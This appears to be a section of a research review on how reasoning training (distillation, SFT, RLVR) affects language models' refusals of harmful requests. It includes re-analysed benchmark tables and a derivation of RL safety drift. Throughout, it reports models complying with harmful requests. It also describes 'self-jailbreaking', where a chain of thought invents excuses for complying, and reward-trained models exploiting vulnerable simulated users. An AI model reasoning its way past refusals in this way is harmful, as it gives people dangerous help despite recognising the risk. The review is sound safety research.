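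The headline figure shows reasoning models doing worse on all six dimensions. The safety score falls from 80% to 20%, ethical judgement from 59.1% to 25.7%, and privacy from 77.6% to 17.3%. But these scores come from models trained in different ways. The safety score comes from distilled models, the only kind Kini and colleagues tested for safety. For each of the other five dimensions, the figure shows the training route with the worst result, which was reinforcement learning for stereotyping and SFT for the other four. The figure fairly shows what can go wrong under at least one training route, but a reader could easily mistake it for the profile of a typical reasoning model.

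There is also a problem with the averages. Kini and colleagues pair each reasoning model with a chat model of the same size, but the published average for chat models includes all five of them, even where a training route has no counterpart to some. One of the five, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has no distilled or SFT counterpart in the main comparison and does unusually well on several tests. Averaging only the paired chat models, from the same per-model results, changes the picture for distillation:

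| Measure (%) | All five chat models | Paired chat models only | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, SFT | 17.7 | 24.0 | 41.9 |
| Toxicity, distillation | 17.7 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| Ethical judgement, SFT | 59.1 | 59.6 | 25.7 |
| Ethical judgement, distillation | 59.1 | 53.4 | 52.5 |
| Private data leaked, SFT | 22.4 | 31.6 | 82.7 |
| Private data leaked, distillation | 22.4 | 28.0 | 5.1 |

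(Higher is better for ethical judgement and worse for the other two. The SFT figures for ethical judgement leave out the 1.5B model, which gave no usable answers.)

When the models are properly paired, the distilled models are about as toxic on average as the chat models and about as accurate on ethics questions. But two of the four distilled models were more toxic than their counterparts by about 11 points, and the other two were less toxic, by 5 and 17 points. The distilled models did much better on privacy. The prompts in that test contained people's personal details and three examples of declining to reveal such details, followed by a request for one of the details.

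The SFT models (the s1.1 series) did badly on toxicity and privacy even with proper pairing. In the toxicity test, the model continues an offensive sentence. When the system prompt forbade toxic output, the paired chat models' toxicity fell from 24.0% to 18.7%, while the SFT models' toxicity stayed at about 41%. When the system prompt asked for toxicity, the two groups scored almost the same, 47.5% and 49.2%. The SFT models seem to have become less responsive to the system prompt. The privacy result fits this, because they also ignored the examples of declining. This is a concern for developers who rely on system prompts to control a model's behavior.

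The fall in ethical judgement is much less alarming than it looks. The test asks whether an everyday action was "wrong" or "not wrong", and the SFT models mostly declined to answer, which doesn't give anyone harmful help. Some of these responses may not even be refusals. The smallest SFT model "refused" 100% of the short questions when given no examples and none when given five, so it had probably failed to put its verdict in the required form. The 7B model was right on only 19.5% of the questions it answered, when guessing would get about half right. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, scored only 26.4%. Scores so far below chance suggest a problem with the test or with how the answers were read at least as much as poor moral judgement.

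Formatting also affects the test on recent events, where an answer counts as accurate only if it matches the reference exactly. On questions from 2023, the distilled 14B model's accuracy was 2.5%, compared with 11.0% for its paired chat model. But it gave the right answer inside a longer response 18.2% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the chat model. The combined totals are 20.6% for the distilled model and 19.6% for the chat model, so the distilled model's responses were wordier but contained the right answer about as often. The larger SFT models' combined scores did fall, mostly because they refused about four questions in five.

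The remaining result is the fall in safety from 80% to 20%, which comes from the audit's only direct test of whether models refuse harmful requests. The test used adversarial prompts from the HADES dataset, and a 60-point drop is too large for formatting to explain. Whether distillation caused the drop depends on which models DeepSeek distilled R1 into.

### Where the distilled models started

Published papers disagree about whether the distilled models were made from instruction-tuned models or base models. Zhang and colleagues state that all six distilled models derive from instruction-tuned models. Kini and colleagues likewise describe distillation as converting an instruction-tuned model into a reasoning model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) instead lists base models as the starting points for the two distilled models it examines.

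An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* lists the starting checkpoint of each of the six distilled models, and only one of those checkpoints is instruction-tuned.

| Distilled model | DeepSeek started from | Zhang and colleagues compared it with | Kini and colleagues compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
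| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | – |

The confusion may have started with DeepSeek, since the introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* says that the distilled models outperform their "original instruction-tuned counterparts". The word "original" suggests that each distilled model was trained from its counterpart, but five of the six were trained from a related model instead. The two smallest in the audit by Kini and colleagues are less closely related to their counterparts, because DeepSeek trained them from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics and the audit compares them with the general-purpose chat versions.

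None of the four distilled models in that audit started from the model it is compared with. The fall from 80% to 20% therefore doesn't show that distillation removed refusals, because the starting checkpoints may never have had them. The distilled models are still less safe on these prompts, which matters to anyone choosing between the two kinds of model. The most likely reason is a lack of safety training. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* points out that DeepSeek documents no safety-specific training for the distilled models.

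The audit's measure of drift has the same defect. Kini and colleagues measured the distilled 1.5B model's KL divergence from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Distillation didn't start from that model, so the divergence can't measure how far distillation moved the 1.5B model.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the 14B model shows the largest apparent drop in recognising risky content, which they attribute to distillation. But DeepSeek started from the base version, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test, and distillation may even have improved that version's ability to recognise such content.

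Only the Llama 70B comparison is a true before-and-after test, and it showed no overall loss of refusals on the Chinese benchmark. The model refused fewer discriminatory questions after the change (19.8%, down from 25.9%) but more questions that the benchmark classes as violating values (81.2%, up from 72.2%).

Even this pair lacks a control, because nobody has published a version of the 70B model trained on the same answers without the chains of thought. The non-reasoning examples in DeepSeek's training data may have contained refusals that offset a loss caused by the reasoning examples.

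The SFT models in the audit might provide a second set of valid pairs. Kini and colleagues treat the s1.1 models as continuations of the Qwen2.5 chat models. If they are right, the toxicity and privacy results are real before-and-after losses. The audit didn't include the HADES safety test for these models, so it doesn't show whether they became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### What the scoring changes

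Even with the right starting checkpoint, a measured loss depends on the scoring method. For example, whether the judge reads the chain of thought made a large difference to R1's HarmBench score. Ren et al. and Kini et al. score only the final answer. That suits a comparison with chat models, but it misses harmful material in the reasoning, which anyone running an open model can read.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge's cutoff. Under the rubric that Ren and colleagues used, only a 5 counts as a successful attack, and a response scores 4 if it contains explicitly prohibited content but doesn't completely fulfil the request. Models trained on chains of thought tended to add warnings and caveats, and some of their harmful answers may have scored 4 for that reason. If so, the 53.7% is an underestimate. But the rubric follows a broad usage policy written by Meta, and not every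 response that scores 5 is seriously harmful. One published example is a high-risk trading strategy that the model gave after warning about the extreme risk.

The thinking budget, the number of tokens a model may write before the test cuts it off, affects reasoning models far more than chat models. Ren and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens. Their fully trained 14B model averaged about 3,300 on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, compared with about 500 for the base model. A limit of 2,000 tokens would hardly affect the base model but would probably cut off many of the trained model's responses before the answer began, which could make it look safer than it is. A larger budget might also change whether the model complies with a harmful request, because longer reasoning could either identify the harm or produce a justification for complying. Ren and colleagues used a single limit for their safety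 test, so their results can't show which effect is stronger.

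## Does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks preserve refusals?

RLVR seems to preserve refusals much better than SFT on reasoning traces, but not perfectly. In the most direct comparison, chat models' rate of harmful answers rose by 0.5 to 4 percentage points after RLVR and by 15 to 34 points after SFT. The comparison is not quite fair, because the RLVR models also learned much less. Several other models trained with reinforcement learning are plainly unsafe, but most had probably become unsafe before that training began.

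### The theoretical case

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue mathematically that RLVR leaves safety alone as long as the reward has nothing to do with safety. Their argument takes one prompt at a time and sorts the model's possible responses into paths, such as refusing or complying. Each path *r* has three properties:

- *p*_ref(*r*), its probability under the reference model, which is usually the starting checkpoint
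- *g*(*r*), its success probability, meaning the chance that the checker rewards it
- *s*(*r*), the chance that it is safe

Training looks for new path probabilities *p*(*r*) that maximise the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\sum_r p(r)\,g(r) \; - \; \beta \sum_r p(r)\log\frac{p(r)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)}$$

Now define a weight *w*(*r*) = exp(*g*(*r*)/β), and let E[*w*] be its average under the reference model. Substituting β log *w* for *g* turns the objective into

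$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}[w] \; - \; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*), \qquad p^*(r) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)\,w(r)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The first term doesn't depend on *p*, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is *p* = *p*\*. In other words, the ideal RLVR model is the reference model with each path's probability multiplied by exp(*g*/β) and then rescaled. Its expected safety is E[*sw*]/E[*w*]. Since E[*sw*] equals E[*s*]E[*w*] + Cov(*s*, *w*), the change in safety is

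$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with the covariance also taken under the reference model. If safe and unsafe paths earn the same reward, the covariance is zero and safety stays where it was. (Cho and colleagues present this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof establishes the equality, which also gives the direction.)

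Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. A mathematics checker gives both responses zero reward, so both weights are 1 and the probabilities don't change. Now suppose compliance earns an effective reward of 0.1, perhaps because a faulty checker accepts one compliant answer in ten. At β = 0.05, the weight on compliance is exp(0.1/0.05) = exp(2), or about 7.4. The probability of refusing then falls from 0.9 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 7.4), or about 0.55.

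Only the ratio of *g* to β matters here. Cho and colleagues trained their own models with a β of 0.0001 at 7B and 0.001 at 32B. At 0.001, an effective reward of only 0.002 for compliance would cause the same fall. With β this small, the KL penalty offers almost no protection once compliance is rewarded, so the argument depends on harmful answers receiving no reward.

Cho and colleagues also show that when the reward does depend on safety, safety can't change by more than the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of distance between the new and the reference probabilities. In the example above this limit is 1.17, which rules nothing out because safety only ranges from 0 to 1.

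### What the theorem leaves out

The derivation optimises each prompt separately, as if the model were a lookup table with one entry per prompt, so it can't describe drift that reaches untrained prompts through shared weights. The theorem shows that the reward creates no incentive to stop refusing, but refusals can erode without one, as Qi and colleagues found when they fine-tuned chat models on ordinary instructions.

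The theorem also describes a run that has fully optimised its objective. Real runs stop well before that point, and Cho and colleagues deliberately stopped theirs early.

They conclude from their results that safety depends on whether the reward is verifiable, but their derivation never uses verifiability and would hold equally for a learned reward model. It requires the reward to be unrelated to safety on the prompt in question, which a checker doesn't guarantee. If a coding problem asks for a working password cracker, a compliant answer can pass the tests, while a refusal fails them.

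### The pooled result and the starting checkpoints

The experiment in the same paper covers six models trained with RLVR and two trained with SFT on reasoning traces. Cho and colleagues trained three of the RLVR models themselves and took the others from public releases. They compared each model with the checkpoint they list as its starting point, which most of the audits discussed earlier did not do.

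Every model was given 1,418 harmful prompts from five test sets. The largest set was a sample of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, which covers a broad range of harms. The other four covered hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and general harmful questions. A classifier from HarmBench labeled each answer as harmful or not. Pooled over all models and prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell by 0.032 after RLVR (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.041) and rose by 0.2475 after SFT.

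The pooled RLVR figure looks like a small improvement in safety, but it mixes chat models with base models that had received no safety tuning. Separating the models by starting checkpoint gives a different picture:

| Starting checkpoint | Further training | Harmful answers on BeaverTails | Change over all five sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RLVR, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% → 38.0% | −20.4 |
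| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RLVR, GRPO | 62.6% → 52.6% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RLVR, GRPO | 26.1% → 28.2% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3% → 14.9% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 14.3% → 17.1% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 9.9% → 15.7% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% → 27.5% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% → 50.3% | +34.3 |

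(The last column follows from the published rates for the five sets, weighted by their number of prompts. Its averages match the two pooled figures to within a tenth of a point.)

All of the apparent improvement comes from the two models, trained with REINFORCE++ and GRPO, that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This base model, specialised in mathematics, had little safety to lose because it already gave harmful answers to about 60% of the prompts. The two trained models may have given less usable answers rather than more refusals. The HarmBench classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful, and a second judge's harmfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, barely changed on BeaverTails (2.90 before training, 2.76 and 2.86 after).

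The other four RLVR models all became slightly more harmful. The 7B chat model's increase on BeaverTails is small enough to be chance. The 32B chat model's increase is nearly four times the standard error of the difference, and the second judge's score also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. On the other four test sets, the 32B model was no more harmful than before, giving about 39 harmful answers to 418 prompts, compared with 40 before training. So RLVR probably eroded the 32B model's safety a little on one broad set of prompts. SFT from the same checkpoint eroded it several times more.

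The RLVR and SFT versions of the 32B model also differ in how much their reasoning improved. RLVR raised the model's score from 81.6% to 82.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 13.3% to 16.7% on the harder AIME 2024 exam, which is equivalent to one more problem out of 30. The two SFT models reached 93.2% and 91.6% on MATH500, and 60.0% and 53.3% on AIME. Because RLVR hardly changed the model, there was little opportunity for safety behavior to be lost. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much safety the model would lose if RLVR improved its reasoning as much as SFT did.

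The plain Qwen2.5-7B base model is more informative because RLVR substantially improved its MATH500 score, from 64.6% to 78.2%. Its harmful-answer rate rose by only 2.6 points. But it is a base model, so this is weak evidence about refusals learned in a safety stage.

The prompt format may also have affected the results. Cho and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to every request and left out both system messages and the special markers that chat models normally receive. They found that harmfulness scores changed when they removed that sentence. The chat models might refuse more in ordinary use than they did in this test, both before and after training.

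### Unsafe models from reinforcement learning

The audit by Kini and colleagues seems to contradict these results. It reports that toxicity averaged 31.4% for models trained with GRPO and 17.7% for chat models, or 20.9% and 13.5% when the system prompt forbade toxic output. Agreement with stereotyped statements rose from 4.9% to 14.4% under neutral prompts. Under "untargeted" jailbreaks, which tell the model to ignore its content policy without naming a group to attack, it rose from 1.8% to 11.2%.

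The toxicity result holds when the models are properly paired. The chat counterparts of the three GRPO models in that average have a mean of only about 10%, so the gap is wider than the published one. However, the rise in stereotyping under neutral prompts comes entirely from one small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, which agreed with 43.0% of the statements. The other two GRPO models agreed with almost none.

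Kini and colleagues treat DeepScaleR as a chat model converted by GRPO. Its scores suggest a different history, because they are close to those of R1's distilled 1.5B model on nearly every test:

| Measure (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | R1's distilled 1.5B model | DeepScaleR-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral prompt | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, prompt forbidding it | 10.5 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
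| Stereotyping, neutral prompt | 16.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Stereotyping, untargeted jailbreak | 6.0 | 25.0 | 22.8 |
| Harmless ethics questions refused | 0.0 | 49.8 | 46.4 |

The most likely explanation is that DeepScaleR's developers started from the distilled model, not the chat model. If so, the effect of reinforcement learning is the difference between the last two columns, which is small and goes in both directions. Most of the difference from the chat model would have existed before reinforcement learning.

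In the same audit, Kini and colleagues also tested DeepCoder-1.5B, which was trained on code, and found a similar rise in toxicity, to 23.9%. They took this as a sign that GRPO itself was responsible, whatever the subject of the training data, but a shared starting checkpoint would explain this result too, and just as well. DeepCoder-14B also scores close to R1's distilled 14B model on stereotyping, with 5.6% against 4.0% under untargeted jailbreaks and 57.0% against 54.0% under targeted ones.

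The two remaining models, both 4B models from the Qwen3 family, had toxicity of about 35% under neutral prompts, compared with 8.6% for the chat version. The audit gives no evidence that either model started from that chat version, so the difference could come from any stage of their training. The audit also left the GRPO models out of its refusal test, so it did not directly test whether GRPO makes models comply with more harmful requests.

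Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested harmful requests on a range of reasoning models and found attack success rates of 60% to 95%, compared with below 5% for their non-reasoning counterparts. They describe two of the reasoning models as trained only by reinforcement learning, but correct this in an appendix footnote for one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which started from R1's distilled model. The other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, is the best candidate for a model that RLVR alone made unsafe. However, Yong and Bach give its starting point only as "Qwen3", which could mean either the base model or the safety-tuned one. If it was the base model, UniReason had no safety tuning for RLVR to undo.

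### Why training on the model's own answers may forget less

Researchers have also compared how SFT and reinforcement learning cause forgetting of any kind. Their results are relevant to the problem the theorem leaves out, because they measure how training on one task changes behaviour on others.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solving arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They then measured the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training data, including two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

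SFT on answers from a larger model caused severe forgetting. When Llama-3.1-8B learned the general-knowledge task this way, it gained 11.1 points on that task and lost an average of 38.5 on the others. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the others. For the two larger models, the average drop was between 5.6 and 38.5 points after SFT and never more than 3.4 after GRPO. The models often learned more with GRPO, so in those runs, less learning can't explain why they forgot less. Cho and colleagues' comparison doesn't control for how much the models learned.

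Chen and colleagues attribute GRPO's low forgetting to on-policy data, meaning answers that the current version of the model has just written. Training on correct answers collected once from the starting checkpoint still caused a lot of forgetting, but collecting new answers at the start of every pass through the data removed most of it. The KL penalty was not the reason, since GRPO gave similar results with the penalty's weight β at 0.05 and at zero, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. A simpler algorithm without GRPO's group-relative advantage also caused little forgetting.

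Chen and colleagues used a toy simulation to illustrate how this could work. They represented a model's behaviour as a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for something close to the new task. Imitation moved probability from the old hump to cover the new target. Reinforcement learning slid the second hump towards the target and left the old one almost intact. When they moved the target further away, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too. A chat model that already reasons a little may therefore keep its refusals through RLVR better than one that has to learn a very different way of answering.

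*Retaining by Doing* indirectly supports the view that RLVR preserves refusals. Its published figure is an average of the two safety tests and tests of mathematics and other skills, so gains elsewhere could offset a loss of refusals. None of its three tasks required the very long chains of thought that reasoning models write.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting follows the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting version, measured on the new task, and that on-policy training tends to find solutions with a smaller divergence. If this held for refusals, developers could estimate the risk from the mathematics run itself. But Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between divergence and forgetting in their own runs. GRPO had the smallest divergences and losses, but among the SFT runs a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. When Llama-3.2-1B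 learned the general-knowledge task, for example, its divergence was larger when it imitated the larger model than when it imitated its own earlier answers (48.4 against 39.3), but it lost less on the other tasks (28.9 points against 34.6).

On-policy training also limits what the model can learn from a bad reward. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) used GRPO to train 11 chat models on conversations with simulated users. Half the users were more satisfied by answers that went along with harmful plans or flattered their opinions. A language model predicted each user's satisfaction and supplied the reward, so this was not RLVR, but safety and reward were related.

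Eshuijs and colleagues argue that a safety-tuned model has a buffer in this situation, because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model writes. They sampled five answers per prompt, so a harmful answer with a probability of one in a thousand would appear in only about one group in 200, and the reward could rarely favour it. The buffer wasn't always enough. In a therapy setting, larger models exploited vulnerable users less than smaller ones (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but when users asked a general assistant for advice on harmful plans, larger models exploited them more (+0.81).

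### Gentler supervised fine-tuning

Training by imitation, as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), may not always erode refusals. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) retested the case where Chen and colleagues had found the worst forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain and caused essentially no loss on the other tasks. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but reported that SFT then learned too little.

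Training settings can greatly affect how much earlier ability a model keeps, even when they barely affect the new task. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, gentler settings gave about one point less accuracy on tool use than aggressive ones but preserved nine more points of earlier ability. They averaged earlier ability over nine categories, including resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful prompts. Most of the losses under aggressive settings came from free-response tests, a group that includes both safety tests.

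On-policy training still had some advantage. On American bar exam questions, the best SFT run gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while an on-policy method called self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. In self-distillation, a copy of the model that has seen the worked answer guides the model's own attempts. This method also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. Imitation and on-policy training therefore seem to differ in degree, by an amount that seems to depend partly on how carefully developers tune each method.

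Careless SFT can do a lot of damage with very little data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned safety-tuned models on 100 harmless examples of ordinary instructions. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI requests rose from 0% to above 52%, even with examples selected because their updates conflicted least with safety training.

Developers usually choose a reasoning model's training settings by its scores on mathematics and code. The large safety losses in OpenThinker and s1.1 may partly reflect such choices, and a lower learning rate might have preserved more refusals. This remains untested, because Joshi and colleagues didn't train on long chains of thought. Ren and colleagues' controlled experiment is a reason for caution, since they used the same fine-tuning procedure on two datasets and the one with chains of thought still harmed safety far more.

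### Differences that could reconcile the findings

The starting checkpoint explains most of the apparent conflict. Safety losses were small where RLVR clearly began from a safety-tuned chat model, as in three of Cho and colleagues' pairs. The models with poor safety records either appear to descend from R1's distilled models or have an unclear starting point. Under the theorem, a model stays only as safe as its reference, so RLVR would have preserved their lack of safety.

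Run length may explain some of what remains. Cho and colleagues stopped training early, and Chen and colleagues made two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 problems. Developers of competitive reasoning models train for longer and change the model's behaviour much more, which leaves more room for drift. Olmo 3's larger version became safer during extended reinforcement learning, which is encouraging but hard to interpret because not all of its training tasks were checkable.

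The KL weight looks less important. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' runs, and Cho and colleagues' 32B model lost more safety than their 7B model despite a penalty ten times as large. That comparison is inconclusive because the models differ in size, and a penalty that is unnecessary in a short run might still help in a long one.

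## Why do reasoning models comply with requests they recognise as harmful?

Reasoning models that fulfil harmful requests can usually still identify those requests as unsafe. This has two main explanations. Reasoning training may have removed the model's tendency to refuse, or the model may still have that tendency but produce a chain of thought that overrides it. Experiments support both explanations, and the most closely studied model shows signs of each.

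### Forgetting and override

The forgetting hypothesis is that reasoning training changes the weights that refusals depend on, so the model no longer tends to refuse. This is the usual explanation for why ordinary fine-tuning erodes refusals. The override hypothesis is that the tendency to refuse survives, but the chain of thought supplies reasons to comply that outweigh it. Switching off the chain of thought, or changing its content, should therefore restore refusals under the override hypothesis but not under the forgetting hypothesis.

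Models seem to learn to recognise harmful requests before safety tuning. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their chat versions. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probes already worked in the base models, and post-training didn't systematically improve them. In all 18 pairs, however, post-training strengthened the push towards refusal words on harmful prompts, mainly in the later layers of the network. A model could therefore lose most of what safety tuning taught it and still recognise a harmful request, so recognition alone doesn't show that safety tuning was overridden rather than forgotten.

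### Self-jailbreaking

The best-known evidence for override comes from Yong and Bach, who gave models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. Reasoning models trained on harmless problems in mathematics, science or code had attack success rates of 60% to 95%, compared with below 5% for their non-reasoning counterparts. Each reasoning model had 500 tokens to think, and a judge scored only the final answer, from 1 to 5, with a threshold of 2 for a successful attack.

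Yong and Bach then asked the reasoning models to classify the same requests, and the models correctly labelled 95% to 99% of them as unsafe. This is weaker evidence than the chains of thought, because every request was harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model noted the problem, then supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and answered. Other chains of thought treated a request as fiction or speculated about legal exceptions. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of the cases they found, the chain of thought had also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

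The excuses don't seem to come from the reasoning data. One of the models, s1.1, learned from only 1,000 problems, and Yong and Bach found none of the most frequent self-jailbreaking phrases in them.

To see what these sentences do inside a model, they studied s1.1-7B, which descends from the safety-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This makes it a true before-and-after pair, unlike most of R1's distilled models. They looked for two directions in the activations, meaning patterns of numbers that become stronger or weaker as the model's behaviour changes:

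- For the compliance direction, they gave the Qwen model 100 safety-related questions, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Some system prompts told it to comply and others told it to refuse. The contrast between its activations in the two cases gives the direction.
- For the perceived-harmfulness direction, they asked the model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and used system prompts to push it towards one label or the other.

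They then measured how far the activations at any point in a response lay along each direction. For layer *l*, with activation *h*_l and direction *v*_l, the score is

$$\frac{h_l \cdot v_l}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

where *V* joins the directions from all layers into one long vector, which makes the layers comparable.

The researchers then tested individual sentences. For 102 hand-checked examples, they paused s1.1-7B whenever it wrote a self-jailbreaking sentence and had it rewrite that sentence until the self-jailbreaking was gone. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the replacements barely changed either score (−0.2 and +0.1). Since the preceding text was identical, the sentence itself must have caused the difference. But the experiment measured activations, so it doesn't show how often the replacement would have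 led to a refusal.

A steering test provides some evidence for that link. Yong and Bach added the perceived-harmfulness direction to s1.1-7B's activations just after a self-jailbreaking sentence. Without steering, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the request. Refusals became more common as the steering got stronger, so the model could still refuse after writing an excuse for complying. This doesn't prove that a drop in perceived harmfulness caused the original answers, because strong enough steering might produce refusals whatever the cause.

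Another of Yong and Bach's results fits forgetting better. At the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B had a strongly positive compliance score and its starting checkpoint had a strongly negative one, so the chain of thought can't have caused the difference. Yong and Bach combine the two findings, proposing that reasoning training makes a model more compliant and that self-jailbreaking then makes the request seem less harmful. They contrast this account with simple forgetting, but its first half looks a lot like forgetting.

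### How many failures self-jailbreaking explains

Self-jailbreaking sentences appeared in only 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. Yong and Bach acknowledge that something else must explain the rest. Even these figures may overstate the effect of self-jailbreaking, because they count every harmful answer whose chain of thought contains such a sentence, whether or not the sentence affected the answer. When Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with some safety examples mixed in, about 37% of its safe answers still came after self-jailbreaking. The self-rationalising phrases that Ren and colleagues counted also didn't always lead to harmful answers.

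Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much higher share in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They sampled 2,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset and used a language model to check whether the reasoning had identified a risk. The reasoning had done so in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, and in 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how self-jailbreaking is defined. Mao and colleagues include cases where the model identifies a risk but decides that a warning is enough, which made up 57% of R1's self-jailbreaks. In another 41%, the model reinterpreted the user's intentions as harmless, the pattern closest to Yong and Bach's examples. These reinterpretations account for about 38% of R1's unsafe answers, within the range of 20% to 60%. A model that answers with a warning may never have learned that some requests call for a refusal,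 in which case it did not talk itself out of refusing.

Qwen3 models allow a more direct test of override because their chain of thought can be switched off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues found that turning thinking on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes they tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports increases of 6 to 15 points in four Qwen3 models. The largest was in the 32B model, from 7.6% to 23.1%.

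Forgetting can't explain these differences, because the weights are the same whether thinking is on or off. A coverage gap could explain them if Qwen's safety training included fewer examples with thinking on. But most of the unsafe answers from the smallest model that Latif and colleagues tested would remain unexplained, because it gave unsafe answers to 47.1% of the requests without thinking, compared with 52.8% with thinking.

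### When the model settles on an answer

Reasoning can override refusal only if the chain of thought affects whether the model complies. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested this on four open models with 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, the researchers generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains, which would not happen if the outcome were settled before reasoning began. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome was almost certain given the chain of thought.

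To find out where in the chain the outcome formed, they took 32 prompts per model on which different chains led to different outcomes. They cut each chain after each sentence in turn and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. The outcome often stopped varying after a single sentence with the Llama 8B model distilled from R1, but settled gradually with GPT-OSS-20B.

Small differences in the opening sentence of its reasoning could determine whether the distilled model complied. On a request for instructions for identity theft, reasoning that began with the model "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led to a compliance score of 0.98 out of 1. When the first sentence instead said that "someone is asking me" how to do it, the score was zero. The same openings had similar effects on R1's distilled Qwen 7B model, so both models may have learned these associations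 from R1. The researchers suggest that distillation may teach the form of deliberation without its full function. But GPT-OSS-20B is larger and was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, so distillation isn't the only possible reason it behaved differently from the distilled model.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) pose the main challenge to the override hypothesis in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They trained probes on the activations at the first token of the chain of thought in four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Olmo 3 Think, and the probes predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random refusal above a random compliant answer, so guessing would score 0.5. The first word predicted almost nothing, so the probes were using information in the activations that the word didn't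 reveal.

They also cut the reasoning short at various points and sampled several answers from each point. After the first 20% of the chain, further reasoning rarely changed the outcome. Some chains of thought seemed to switch between refusing and complying, but about 74% of these switches came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed, so the visible deliberation was unlikely to affect the answer. Many self-jailbreaking sentences may likewise be rationalisations of a choice the model has in effect already made.

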